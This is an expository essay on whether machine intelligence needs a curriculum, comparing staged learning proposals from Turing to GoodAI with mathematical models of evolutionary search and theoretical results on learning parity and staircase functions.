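# Does Intelligence Require a Step-by-Step Path? Curricula and the Example of Evolution

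## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs a curriculum?

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks arranged so that the earlier ones make the later ones easier. Schools work this way, and since the early days of artificial intelligence some researchers have thought that machines will also need to master simple abilities first and then combine them into complex ones. The argument is mostly about efficiency. Learning a complex ability means searching for it among a vast number of possible behaviours, and a search that can build on useful partial solutions may take exponentially fewer steps than one that must find the whole ability at once.

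Biological evolution produced human intelligence, yet no teacher set its tasks or put them in order. This history can be read as evidence that a curriculum is unnecessary, or as evidence in favour of one, because brains became complex gradually. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the words mean. "Curriculum" can mean a teacher's plan or merely a favourable order of events, and "necessary" can mean anything from "impossible without" to "quicker with".

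An incremental path is a route to a complex ability through simpler abilities, each of which the learner keeps and builds on. An intermediate step is a partial solution along this path. A curriculum is one way to put a learner on an incremental path, but perhaps not the only one.

### How evolution searches

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and selection. The members of a population must differ, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. Offspring must also resemble their parents, which they do because they inherit their genes, with occasional random mutations. When these conditions hold, the variants that reproduce better become more common, so the next mutations arise in a population that already carries earlier improvements. Useful changes therefore accumulate, and no single mutation has to produce a complicated organ.

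Nothing in this process looks ahead. A mutation spreads because of its effect on reproduction now, and its possible value as part of some future organ counts for nothing. (Chance can also carry a useless or slightly harmful mutation through a population, especially a small one.)

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over a fitness landscape. Each point is a possible design, neighboring points differ by one small change, and height represents reproductive success. Selection pushes a population uphill, but the population can get stuck at the top of a low hill, where every small change reduces reproductive success even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere. Such a design is called a local optimum.

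In this picture, an incremental path requires intermediate steps that are "rewarded", meaning that each brings a benefit of its own and the ground rises there. If half an eye or half a language brought no benefit, there would be no upward slope for selection to follow. The landscape also shifts. When the climate changes or a predator becomes faster, a former peak can turn into a slope, and a population that was stuck there can start to move again.

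Machine learning researchers use the same picture, with a score in place of reproductive success. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would reduce the error, then changes them all together. In natural selection, mutations occur at random and the better variants leave more descendants, with no calculation of which changes would help.

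### Gradual learning and guided learning

The game developer Marek Rosa started GoodAI in Prague in 2014 to build general artificial intelligence. The company's paper *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) distinguishes between gradual and guided learning. It calls learning gradual when a learner acquires skills incrementally and bases the more complex ones on those it already has. Learning is guided when a mentor or a society that has already discovered many skills passes them on and shows the learner what makes sense to learn next.

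One example is a newborn child who has to get to an airport. There are far too many possible actions for her to stumble on the right sequence. Her learning is gradual because she first learns to crawl, then to walk, and can use those skills on the way. It is guided because her parents teach her to walk and to open doors, possibly without knowing that she will ever need to get to an airport.

Learning can be gradual or guided without being both. Someone who teaches herself to juggle, first with two balls and then with three, learns gradually without a guide. Someone who follows a stranger's recipe once has guidance but doesn't build one skill on another.

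GoodAI later made the definitions more exact for a public contest. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, defined a curriculum as a list of tasks T₁, …, Tₙ of increasing complexity. Write ρ(agent, T) for the number of steps an agent needs to solve task T. Their sign of gradual learning is then

ρ(agent that has solved T₁ and T₂, T₃) < ρ(same agent without that experience, T₃).

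The inequality means that learning earlier tasks must save work on a later one. They conceded that meeting this condition is evidence of gradual learning but does not guarantee it. They also required that the agent remain quick at its old tasks, since neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

The same paper uses "guided learning" and "curriculum learning" as two names for one thing. This suits people who design lessons, but it leaves out the possibility that a helpful order could arise without anyone choosing it. The computer scientist Jeff Clune raised that possibility in *AI-GAs* (2019). He thought that generally intelligent machines would probably need effective curricula, but that human designers have limited time and intelligence, and a limited understanding of each artificial student. He considered, as one alternative, a single training environment that contains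 a curriculum within itself. It therefore helps to distinguish a planned curriculum, whose order a designer chose with a goal in mind, from an unplanned curriculum, a sequence of rising challenges that comes from the environment or from competitors.

Guided learning, in GoodAI's sense, requires a mentor who already has the skills. The first intelligent species on Earth cannot have had one, so intelligence in general cannot depend on this kind of guidance. Rosa and Feyereisl's argument does not require guidance to be necessary. They favoured it because a machine without it would waste time rediscovering what evolution and society had already found. Gradual learning is different, because evolution does accumulate changes, and its example may well support an incremental path.

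### How strong a requirement?

The strongest claim is that no learner could ever reach intelligence without a curriculum, however long it had. A single counterexample would refute this, even a very lucky one. The claim is doubtful even without a counterexample. If some finite computer program would be intelligent, a machine that wrote out all possible programs in order of length would eventually write that one, though it would take absurdly long.

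A more moderate claim is that learning without a curriculum is infeasible with realistic resources. Whether this is true depends on whose resources are meant. Evolution had a planet and an enormous amount of time, while a laboratory has a few years and a limited budget, so the claim could be false for evolution and true for the laboratory.

The weakest claim is that a curriculum only makes learning faster. The speedup could be a factor of two, which is convenient, or a factor of a million, in which case learning without the curriculum would be close to infeasible.

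Advocates of staged learning have not always said which of these they meant. Rosa and Feyereisl called it infeasible to learn all skills at once, but only slow and inefficient to let a machine discover its skills by itself. In the airport example they went further and said that learning something wholly new from scratch, such as flying, would be harder for the child or "potentially even impossible". Feyereisl and colleagues called gradual learning "likely a necessary pre-condition" for a broad set of skills, but their inequality measures only the steps saved, so an agent could satisfy it without showing that the stages were necessary.

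### Proposals from Turing to the present

The comparison between teaching a machine and evolution goes back to Turing (1950), which introduced the imitation game. Turing estimated that sixty programmers might write a program for an adult mind in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. To save time, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another, a process he compared to evolution.

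Turing compared this succession of machines, not the lessons, with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He wrote that "one may hope" the process will be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would cure it, whereas evolution relies on random changes.

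Turing's division matters because "evolution had no curriculum" can be a remark about either evolution, which shaped the learner over many generations, or education, which shapes one learner within its lifetime. A human child benefits from both.

Turing also explained why a teacher should do more than reward and punish. If those are the only signals, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. These would provide guidance in the sense used above, which is outside information about the goal that tells the searcher where to look next. Natural selection works only through differences in survival and reproduction,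 so it provides no such guidance.

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) takes up the child machine in detail. It proposes a simulated world made entirely of text, in which a learner interacts with a scripted teacher and a scripted environment. The teacher sets tasks and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The learner is first rewarded for repeating characters and words, then for issuing commands, such as an order to move, and later only if the command has its intended effect. Compound tasks come next. To find an apple, the learner has to move and look repeatedly until one appears, and it eventually learns that asking the teacher for directions is quicker.

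In this scheme, skills from earlier levels are necessary for later ones, but within a level the learner may cycle through the tasks and find its own best sequence. Mikolov and colleagues contrasted this with the "curriculum learning" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009, which orders the training examples for a single task from easy to hard. They thought intelligent machines needed incremental learning in which new skills combine old ones, and they expected later tasks to need much less coaching as skills accumulated. They also remarked that a machine that starts as a blank slate has to catch up on the evolution of the species as well as the development of a child.

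They acknowledged a large debt to Turing but seem to have misread him as assuming that programmers would write most of the child machine by hand. They cited his figure of sixty programmers, but that was his estimate for programming an adult mind directly, which he wanted to avoid. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that programming it would be easy, which brings him closer to their own plan.

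GoodAI was working on a similar idea. Rosa's *R&D Roadmap* (2015) described a "School for AI", and the 2016 framework added the details. A machine would learn in a toy world with simplified physics, through lessons that progress from the world's most basic rules to its most complex, until it could learn on its own. Its results would be used to improve the lessons. Rosa and Feyereisl admitted that teaching in stages might also keep a learner from finding better solutions, just as a child who has learned to walk may never discover a better way to travel.

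In 2017 GoodAI tested the state of the art with a contest in gradual learning. Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, reported more than 500 registrations from 56 countries, but only 13 submissions. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, eight of these were working agents. The staff ran them on a secret curriculum, a harder variant of the public one, with a limit of 24 hours. The best agent completed almost a quarter of the tasks, and some spent the whole 24 hours on the first. The jury named no winner and split $7,000 among four finalists as encouragement. GoodAI planned to repeat the round in 2018, but its *Round results* lists only one further round, on the dangers of a race to build AI.

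The contest is weak evidence on whether intelligence needs a curriculum. A curriculum was not sufficient for these particular learners, but nobody ran the same agents on the final tasks without the stages, so the results can't establish whether the stages helped. GoodAI's earlier roadmap was an ordered list of skills for a machine to acquire, while its 2021/22 roadmap put learning to learn and open-endedness (the continuing production of new challenges and abilities, with no fixed endpoint) among its main research areas.

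More recently, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests an "evolutionary curriculum", in which artificial agents would learn skills in the order that evolution produced them. They would begin with movement and simple sensing, then learn to combine several senses, to deal with predators and prey, to cooperate and finally to use tools. Gradient descent would replace mutation and selection, and each generation would pass what it had learned directly to the next through a compressed artificial "genome". Zador hopes that such machines would make fewer "alien errors", mistakes that no human or animal would make, such as taking a cow for a camel because it stands on sand.

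This is a planned curriculum modelled on evolution, which had no plan. Zador supports it with a short calculation about searching a branching tree, and with the observation that evolution is the only process known to have produced human-like intelligence. That observation is a reasonable ground for trying evolution's route, but it doesn't show that the route is the only one. The order in which traits evolved also doesn't show which ones depended on others. Our ancestors had hair long before they had speech, but speech doesn't require hair. Zador mostly makes the weakest of the three claims about necessity, that artificial systems "may benefit" from similar stages.

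### The objection from evolution

The case against a required curriculum can now be set out as an argument:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Evolution had no curriculum.
3. Evolution was not merely lucky. A similar process, started under similar conditions, would have a fair chance of a similar result.
4. What worked for evolution is affordable for us. Engineers could run a comparable process, or find cheaper substitutes for its expensive parts.
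5. Therefore engineers can build an intelligent machine without a curriculum.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to rebut the claim that intelligence is impossible without a curriculum. The objector also needs premises 3 and 4 to rebut the claim that it is infeasible. The argument has no force against the claim that learning without a curriculum is only slower, because evolution was itself slow, taking some 500 million years to produce the brain by Zador's dating.

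None of the researchers above disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. Evolution had no planned curriculum, but whether it had an unplanned one is an open factual question with two parts: whether evolution can build a complex ability when only the finished ability is rewarded, and, if it cannot, where the rewarded intermediate steps came from. If the environment and competitors supplied a suitable sequence of steps, evolution would still be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs a teacher, but not to the claim that it needs an incremental path.

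The premise about luck is hard to test because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how likely that was. This limits what we can infer about the odds from our own existence. The problem is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Whether engineers could match evolution's results with a feasible amount of time and computation depends on why evolution was slow and how much of its work they can avoid. Turing gave an early defence of the premise that they could when he hoped that an experimenter would be faster than evolution. The forum essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the code that engineers write and human learning to the training run, so that the engineers take over evolution's role entirely. If that is right, nobody has to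 repeat evolution's long search. But it would also somewhat weaken the objection that evolution succeeded without a teacher, because the engineers would be using a different process. A more direct way to test whether their process needs a curriculum is to train machines with and without stages and compare the results.

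## How much can intermediate steps shorten a search?

Suppose a search must get twenty yes-or-no choices right to succeed, with no sign of success before the last one. It may then need about a million trials. Four well-placed intermediate steps reduce this to 80. The example comes from the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, where it supports Zador's proposal for an evolutionary curriculum. It relies on assumptions that are easy to miss. Other models of search, most of them inspired by biology, show what happens when those assumptions change.

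### The search tree

Suppose a search target is one endpoint of a tree that splits in two at each branching point. With N levels of choices, the tree has 2^N endpoints. A searcher with no hints has to try the paths one after another, which takes up to 2^N trials, and about half that on average. If a reliable signal at every branching point shows which branch leads to the target, the searcher gets there in N steps.

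There may also be signals at only a few points along the way, which Mineault and colleagues call waypoints. Suppose that they divide the path into m equal segments. Each segment contains N/m choices and costs at most 2^(N/m) trials, so the whole search costs at most

m · 2^(N/m).

For N = 20 this gives:

| Segments (m) | Choices per segment | Trials per segment, at most | Trials in total, at most |
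|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Counting segments is safer than counting waypoints, because four waypoints divide a path into five segments and the roadmap uses k for both. A search through twenty segments can take 40 steps, because the searcher may have to try both branches at every point. If the signal shows the right branch in advance, 20 steps are enough.

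The first few waypoints shorten the search most. One waypoint halfway cuts the number of trials by a factor of 512, while going from ten segments to twenty doesn't reduce it at all. Spacing also matters, because the longest stretch without a waypoint largely determines the total. Removing one of the four waypoints merges two segments into a gap of eight choices and raises the total from 80 trials to 304, of which the gap accounts for 256. If the only waypoint comes after the fourth choice, the remaining sixteen choices can still take up to 65,536 trials.

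### What the saving assumes

Waypoints help because the trials for each segment add up instead of multiplying. A searcher that recognises each waypoint on reaching it can settle the first four choices before it looks at the next four, so five segments of 16 trials take 80 trials in total. If it can't recognise waypoints, it has to test every combination of the five segments, which is again 16⁵, or 1,048,576. The same happens if it recognises its partial solutions but doesn't keep them, since it then has to find all five in a single run.

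A waypoint must also lie on a route to the target, and the searcher may be unable to check this in advance. Suppose each of four waypoints is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All four are then right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, at least one waypoint is wrong and the searcher never reaches the target, however thoroughly it searches the remaining segments.

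The effect of a wrong waypoint depends on what the searcher can do next. If it can get a fresh and equally reliable set of waypoints after each failure, it needs about 1.5 attempts on average, or 122 trials. If it must resort to blind search, the average rises to roughly 360,000 trials (counting each search at its maximum), about a third of the number needed without waypoints. Very detailed guidance is especially vulnerable to such errors. If the searcher follows a signal at each of the twenty choices and each signal is right 90% of the time, it reaches the target only 12% of the time.

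Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that perfect signals "rarely exist for complex problems". Their calculation shows how much good intermediate steps help a searcher that already has them, but not how to find them. It also concerns a searcher that can only try paths and check them, so learners that generalise from examples require separate theorems.

### Partial credit without a sequence of tasks

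An intermediate step can be a partial match to the target rather than a separate lesson. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave a well-known example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His "weasel" program starts with 28 random characters and must reach a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings, so random guessing would almost never find the line. The program instead makes many copies of its current string with occasional random errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and then copies that one. One of Dawkins's runs reached the full sentence in 43 generations.

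The program has no curriculum, planned or unplanned, because it compares every string with the same sentence by the same rule throughout the run. The search is still incremental, because each correct letter raises a string's score. No letter has to come before any other, so chance determines the order of the intermediate steps.

Having to find the letters in a fixed order would make the search slower. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, analysed a simpler version, a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels (the sentence without its spaces). A wheel that shows the correct letter stays put, and the others spin again in every round. If only the complete sentence counted, a searcher making one guess per second would need about 10²⁵ years. If letters count only from left to right, so that a correct fifth letter doesn't count while the first is still wrong, Arthur's formula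 gives 576 rounds, or about ten minutes. If they count in any order, fewer than 100 rounds are enough. For a sentence of L letters, with a chance p of getting a given letter right in one round, the left-to-right search takes about L/p rounds and the any-order search about (ln L)/p, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Real organisms can't change in just any order, because every intermediate form has to survive. Arthur compares this to a word ladder, a puzzle in which one word is turned into another by changing one letter at a time. HEAD becomes TAIL in four changes if nonsense words are allowed along the way. If every stage must be an English word, one route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. This takes five changes because the third letter changes twice, from A to L and then to I. Some useful steps therefore bring the word no closer to its final form, and in other cases there may be no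 route at all.

The lock also shows how reliably a searcher must keep its gains. Suppose correct wheels occasionally slip and spin again. If each slips more often than about once in 550 rounds, then by Arthur's formula more than one letter will on average be wrong at any moment, and the complete sentence becomes hard to reach. A longer sentence requires wheels that slip less often.

An obvious objection to the weasel program is that it stores the finished sentence and rewards resemblance to it, whereas evolution has no goal. Dawkins himself called the model misleading in this respect. Arthur replies that the stored sentence merely represents a fitness landscape with a single peak. The model is meant to show how long random variation would take to produce something very improbable if partial versions of it were already useful.

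This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the dispute is about whether partial versions are useful. A string with five correct letters out of 28 is gibberish, and it scores points only because the programmer decided to reward resemblance to the target. The program shows how much partial credit would help a search. We need evidence from biology, and from experiments on digital organisms such as those in the Avida program, to tell whether a partly formed eye or language gives any advantage.

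### Improving many genes at once

*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) applies similar reasoning to whole genomes to respond to the objection that evolution has not had enough time. Suppose that L genes each need a better version, and that one round of mutation supplies a better version of any given gene with probability 1/K. The chance of improving all L genes in the same round is 1/K^L, so critics conclude that evolution would need about K^L rounds.

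Wilf and Ewens pointed out that a population doesn't throw away a better gene for the eye when it acquires a better gene for the liver. In their model, a searcher guesses every letter of an L-letter word, learns which letters are correct, keeps those and guesses the rest again. Each round leaves a fraction 1 − 1/K of the missing letters still missing. After r rounds about L(1 − 1/K)^r are left, and the search is nearly over when this number falls to one. Solving for r gives

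r ≈ ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)), or about K ln L.

For L = 20,000 and K = 40, this is about 390 rounds. The number of possible words, 40^20,000, has more than 32,000 digits.

Wilf and Ewens chose these values to resemble a real population. With a million births a year, they estimated about 250 new mutations per gene per year, and they guessed that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, which gives one improvement per gene every 40 years. A round therefore corresponds to a year, and the population would replace all 20,000 genes in about four centuries. This is unrealistically fast, because the model leaves out the generations a favourable mutation needs to spread through a population. Wilf and Ewens also acknowledge that many such mutations disappear by chance before they spread.

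The most important assumption here is that the genes are independent, so that an improvement in one helps whatever the state of the others. If letters instead earned credit only in pairs, when both were correct, each pair would have a 1 in 1,600 chance per round, and the search would take about 15,000 rounds instead of 390. With blocks of five, it would take nearly 900 million rounds. As in the search tree, search time grows exponentially with the number of things that must be right before anything counts, while the number of blocks makes little difference.

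### When credit begins only near the target

A completely new function is harder to evolve. A DNA sequence that is very unlike a working gene may not do the gene's job even slightly, so natural selection has nothing to favour. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models this as a fitness landscape that is flat except near the target. The target can include many sequences, because the search succeeds as soon as the population finds any sequence that differs from a particular ideal sequence in no more than a fixed fraction of its positions.

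They proved that the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence if this fraction is below three quarters, but only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the length) if it is three quarters or above. The threshold is three quarters because DNA has four letters, so two random sequences differ at about three quarters of their positions.

The theorem holds even if the search starts a few mutations from the edge of the target, because random changes tend to lead away from it. If a sequence already matches the ideal one at half its positions, half of all mutations spoil a matching position. The other half change a position that is already wrong, where only one of the three possible changes is correct. A mutation is therefore three times as likely to worsen the match as to improve it. Without selection to preserve the match, the sequence drifts back towards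 matching at a quarter of its positions, as expected by chance.

Finding the target by chance soon becomes infeasible. For a gene of 1,000 letters, a target that tolerates errors at half the positions still contains only about one in 10⁶⁴ of all sequences. Bacteria have existed for at least 3.5 billion years, which amounts to fewer than 10¹⁴ generations even at two or three an hour.

Searching with many populations in parallel doesn't solve the problem if they all start far from the target. If Arthur's lock uses a 26-letter alphabet, a billion random guesses can be expected to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each can be expected to find one of only about twelve. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that the search can still take exponential time when many targets are scattered at random, each surrounded by a broad slope. Recombination,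 the mixing of genes from different parents, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length, which is far too little to offset exponential growth.

These results are compatible with Wilf and Ewens's short search times. In their model, every correct letter helps from the start, so there is an upward slope everywhere. In the flat landscape, the slope begins only near the target. By the theorem, the search can be fast only if the slope extends out to sequences that are no more similar to the target than random sequences are.

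In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) called the paper's arguments "tired, trivial, and maybe even tautological" and compared them to those of creationists. It is indeed unsurprising that a random walk over flat ground rarely finds a small region, but the exact threshold is less obvious. The comparison with creationists also seems unfair, since the paper goes on to propose a way evolution could avoid exponential search times.

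This proposal, the "regeneration process", starts from the fact that organisms sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. The spare copy can then mutate while the original keeps working. Suppose duplication keeps producing copies, and the original is k mutations away from a useful new gene, where k is a small number that doesn't depend on the gene's length. Most copies drift away from that new gene and are very unlikely to return in any reasonable time, but occasionally a copy's first k mutations are exactly the ones needed.

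If a gene of 1,000 letters has two wrong letters, the first mutation has a 2/3,000 chance of correcting one of them, and the second then has a 1/3,000 chance of correcting the other. About one copy in 4.5 million therefore succeeds immediately. With three wrong letters, it is about one in 4.5 billion. These numbers are large, but for a fixed number k of wrong letters they grow only as the gene's length to the power k, so the search time remains polynomial.

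Both conditions are necessary. A single search that starts close to the target still takes exponential time on average, because it will probably wander away, and endless new copies don't help if they all start far away. The intermediate mutations don't need to be beneficial, since Chatterjee and colleagues proved the result for drift without selection. But a gene close to the new one must already exist. As they put it informally, evolution can solve a new problem efficiently if it has already solved a similar one. This is very close to the idea of gradual learning, but it leaves open the question of where the earlier gene came from.

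Chatterjee and colleagues also mention an exception, which is that some functions may be so common among possible sequences that random search finds them anyway. David Bartel and Jack Szostak, for example, isolated a new ribozyme (an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction) from a large pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues think this is conceivable for short sequences but can't be a general solution for long ones.

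### Random evolution and an ideal designer

Unlike these models, the one in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) includes a planner who chooses the best order of steps. An organism in this model is a computer program, and its fitness is the size of the whole number it calculates. A mutation is another program that rewrites the organism, and shorter mutations are more likely. The mutated organism replaces the old one only if it is fitter.

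Chaitin asked how many mutations it takes to reach roughly the largest number that any program of N bits can produce. Exhaustive search, which starts from scratch each time, takes about 2^N. An intelligent designer who chooses the mutations needs about N. Random mutations whose improvements accumulate need roughly N², though *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (Martin-Delgado, 2011) gives a range of N² to N³. Ignoring constant factors, for N = 20 exhaustive search takes about a million mutations, the designer 20, and random evolution between 400 and 8,000.

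The proof concerns organisms that store an approximation to a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. The more binary digits of Ω an organism has right, the larger the number it can calculate. Mutation k adds 1/2^k to the approximation and succeeds if the result is still below Ω. If a designer applies the mutations in order, each settles one more digit. If they arrive at random, mutation k turns up about once in every k trials, or slightly less often. Mutations that arrive out of order do no harm, so the organism can wait for the first, then the second, and so on up to the Nth. This takes about 1 + 2 + … + N trials, or roughly N²/2. The slightly longer waits add a logarithmic factor.

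In this model, accumulating improvements shortens the search much more than planning them does. The search is exponential without accumulation, and once improvements accumulate, planning shortens it by a further factor of somewhere between N and N². For N = 1,000, that is a factor of at least a thousand, which can turn a slow search into a quick one. This gap is only an estimate, because Chaitin had not proved that random evolution must be slower than the designer.

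The model leaves out most of biology. It has a single organism, with no population, competitors or changing environment, and Martin-Delgado notes that it reduces the organism to the information in its DNA. It also requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Chaitin used the oracle both to compare organisms and to discard mutations that would never finish, and thought the second use questionable. This problem may be avoidable, since according to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Abrahão later obtained a similar result, of order N²(log N)², for programs and mutations with limited running time.

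The power of the mutations is harder to justify. A single mutation can run the whole organism, use its output in a calculation and write a new program that incorporates the answer. In earlier work, Chaitin allowed only small changes to a program's bits, which are closer to ordinary genetic mutations, and he could not show that random evolution would do better than exhaustive search. The fitness rule also rewards every improvement in the approximation to Ω, because each one immediately allows the organism to calculate a larger number. Chaitin's organisms therefore always have a rewarded next step available, which real organisms may not.

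## Are there things that can be learned only in stages?

Chaitin's organisms always have a rewarded next step. Theorists have studied a task that has no such step to find out whether stages can be strictly necessary. The task, called parity, is to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s at a hidden set of positions.

Suppose the strings have six bits and the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth. The answer for 101100 is "odd", because all three hidden positions contain a 1. The answer for 110100 is "even", because the 1 in the second position doesn't count. A learner sees many strings with their answers and has to work out which positions matter.

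### A task without partial credit

Suppose also that each bit in the strings is an independent fair coin toss, and that the learner has already discovered the first and third positions. This doesn't help it. Whatever those two bits are, the fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it switches the answer between odd and even. The learner will be right half the time, as it would be by guessing.

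A nearly correct set scores no better than a completely wrong one. If the learner guesses positions 1, 3 and 5, it agrees with the true answer exactly when bits 4 and 5 are equal, which happens half the time. If it guesses positions 2, 5 and 6, it also agrees half the time. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) write in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that "all wrong guesses are indistinguishable". A learner that relies on its score may therefore have to try every possible set. There are only 20 ways to choose three positions out of six, but about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 out of 100.

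Even so, parity can be solved without stages. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then provides an equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_d x_d = y (counting only odd or even),

where the x's are the bits of the string and y is 1 for "odd" and 0 for "even". With somewhat more than d random examples, a computer can almost always find all the s's by Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. This refutes the strongest claim about stages, at least for parity.

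Elimination succeeds because it uses the individual bits of each example. But if even a small share of the answers is wrong, the equations contradict one another. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that learning parity from such noisy answers is generally believed to be computationally hard. Learners that improve a guess by small steps, such as natural selection and limited-precision gradient descent, have trouble even when every answer is correct. Whether parity requires stages therefore depends on the learner.

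### Curricula for parity

Cornacchia and Mossel trained neural networks on parity in two stages, changing the distribution of the strings but keeping the hidden positions the same. In the first stage, 1s were rare. If a string contains a single 1, the answer is "odd" when that 1 is at a hidden position and "even" otherwise, so the network can learn each hidden position separately. In the second stage, the strings were uniformly random. A network trained only on strings with few 1s still makes mistakes on uniformly random strings, because its training data included almost none in which about half the bits are 1s.

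With this curriculum, a two-layer network can learn the parity of any k positions out of d (for even k) in about d³k⁸ calculations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without a curriculum, gradient descent of limited precision needs at least d raised to a power proportional to k. If k grows along with d, learning takes polynomial time with the curriculum and much longer without it. The proof relies on a convenient starting state and an unusual measure of error. With a more common measure, the bound rises to about d¹⁹.

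Cornacchia and Mossel also ran the comparison with more standard training, on 20 hidden positions among 100. When 1s appeared at a rate of one in 40 during the first stage, the network learned the task in 16,000 epochs (rounds of training). Its score on random strings stayed at chance throughout the first stage and then improved quickly in the second. Without a curriculum, the same network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

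This comparison favours the curriculum in one respect, because only the network trained in stages sees strings with few 1s, and somebody has to supply them. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, therefore drew the data for both learners from the same mixture, in which most strings are random and a small fraction have few 1s. The curriculum only puts the strings with few 1s first. A programmer can pick them out by counting 1s, without knowing the hidden positions.

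The proven gap is now much smaller. With the curriculum, the number of training steps a network needs is roughly proportional to d. Without it, the same network needs at least about d² steps if there are six or more hidden positions and fewer than one string in d⁴ is of the helpful type, with few 1s. For d = 100, the gap is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants, when fewer than one string in 100 million is helpful. The lower bound covers fully connected networks of limited size, with any number of layers, as long as random noise disturbs each training step. Nobody knows how to prove such a bound without the noise, although Abbe and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to do better. The curriculum also saves training steps rather than data, because more strings have to be collected when helpful ones are rarer.

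In their experiments, with five hidden positions among 100, the curriculum's effect depended heavily on the mixture. It saved the most data when 1% of the strings had few 1s, but it increased the number of training steps when half of them did. With a million examples, the network learned the task from uniformly random strings alone, so a curriculum can help with a parity this small but isn't necessary.

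A curriculum can also teach the wrong thing. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed tasks called Hamming mixtures, in which one hidden set determines the answer for strings with few 1s and another determines it for the rest. A network that starts on strings with few 1s learns the first set, which is useless later. They proved that for every curriculum with a bounded number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent fails to learn. They conjecture that a curriculum that changes the strings gradually would succeed.

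### Stages inside the task

In these experiments somebody had to arrange the stages. This may be unnecessary if the answers themselves contain simpler parts. It is convenient here to write −1 for each 1 and +1 for each 0, which turns parity into multiplication: x₁x₂x₃ is −1 when an odd number of the three are −1. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied sums of the form

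x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k.

They called such a sum a staircase. Its last term is a parity of k bits, and the other terms lead up to it. If there are ten terms, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 10. Because the terms are uncorrelated, learning x₁ reduces the error to 9, learning x₁x₂ reduces it to 8, and so on. If the target is only the last term, the error starts at 1, and no function of nine or fewer of the bits will reduce it.

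The experiment used 30-bit strings. A five-layer network learned the ten-term staircase almost perfectly, and it learned the terms in order of complexity although nobody had ordered the examples. The same network with the same settings made no progress when it was trained on the last term alone.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) describes a looser kind of staircase, which requires only that the terms can be arranged so that each adds at most one bit that no earlier term contains. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies because the network has already found all four bits when it reaches the long term. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because x₃ and x₄ first appear in the same term. For two-layer networks in a certain mathematical limit, this condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also almost sufficient,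 with exceptions in some symmetrical cases.

The same three researchers then asked what happens when several new bits do arrive together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a target as the largest number of new bits in any one term, once the terms are in the best possible order. They conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks and a restricted class of targets with normally distributed inputs. For eight relevant bits among 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the conjecture gives:

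| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂⋯x₈ alone | 8 | 10¹⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂⋯x₈ | 4 | 10⁶ |
| Full staircase from x₁ to x₁x₂⋯x₈ | 1 | 100 |

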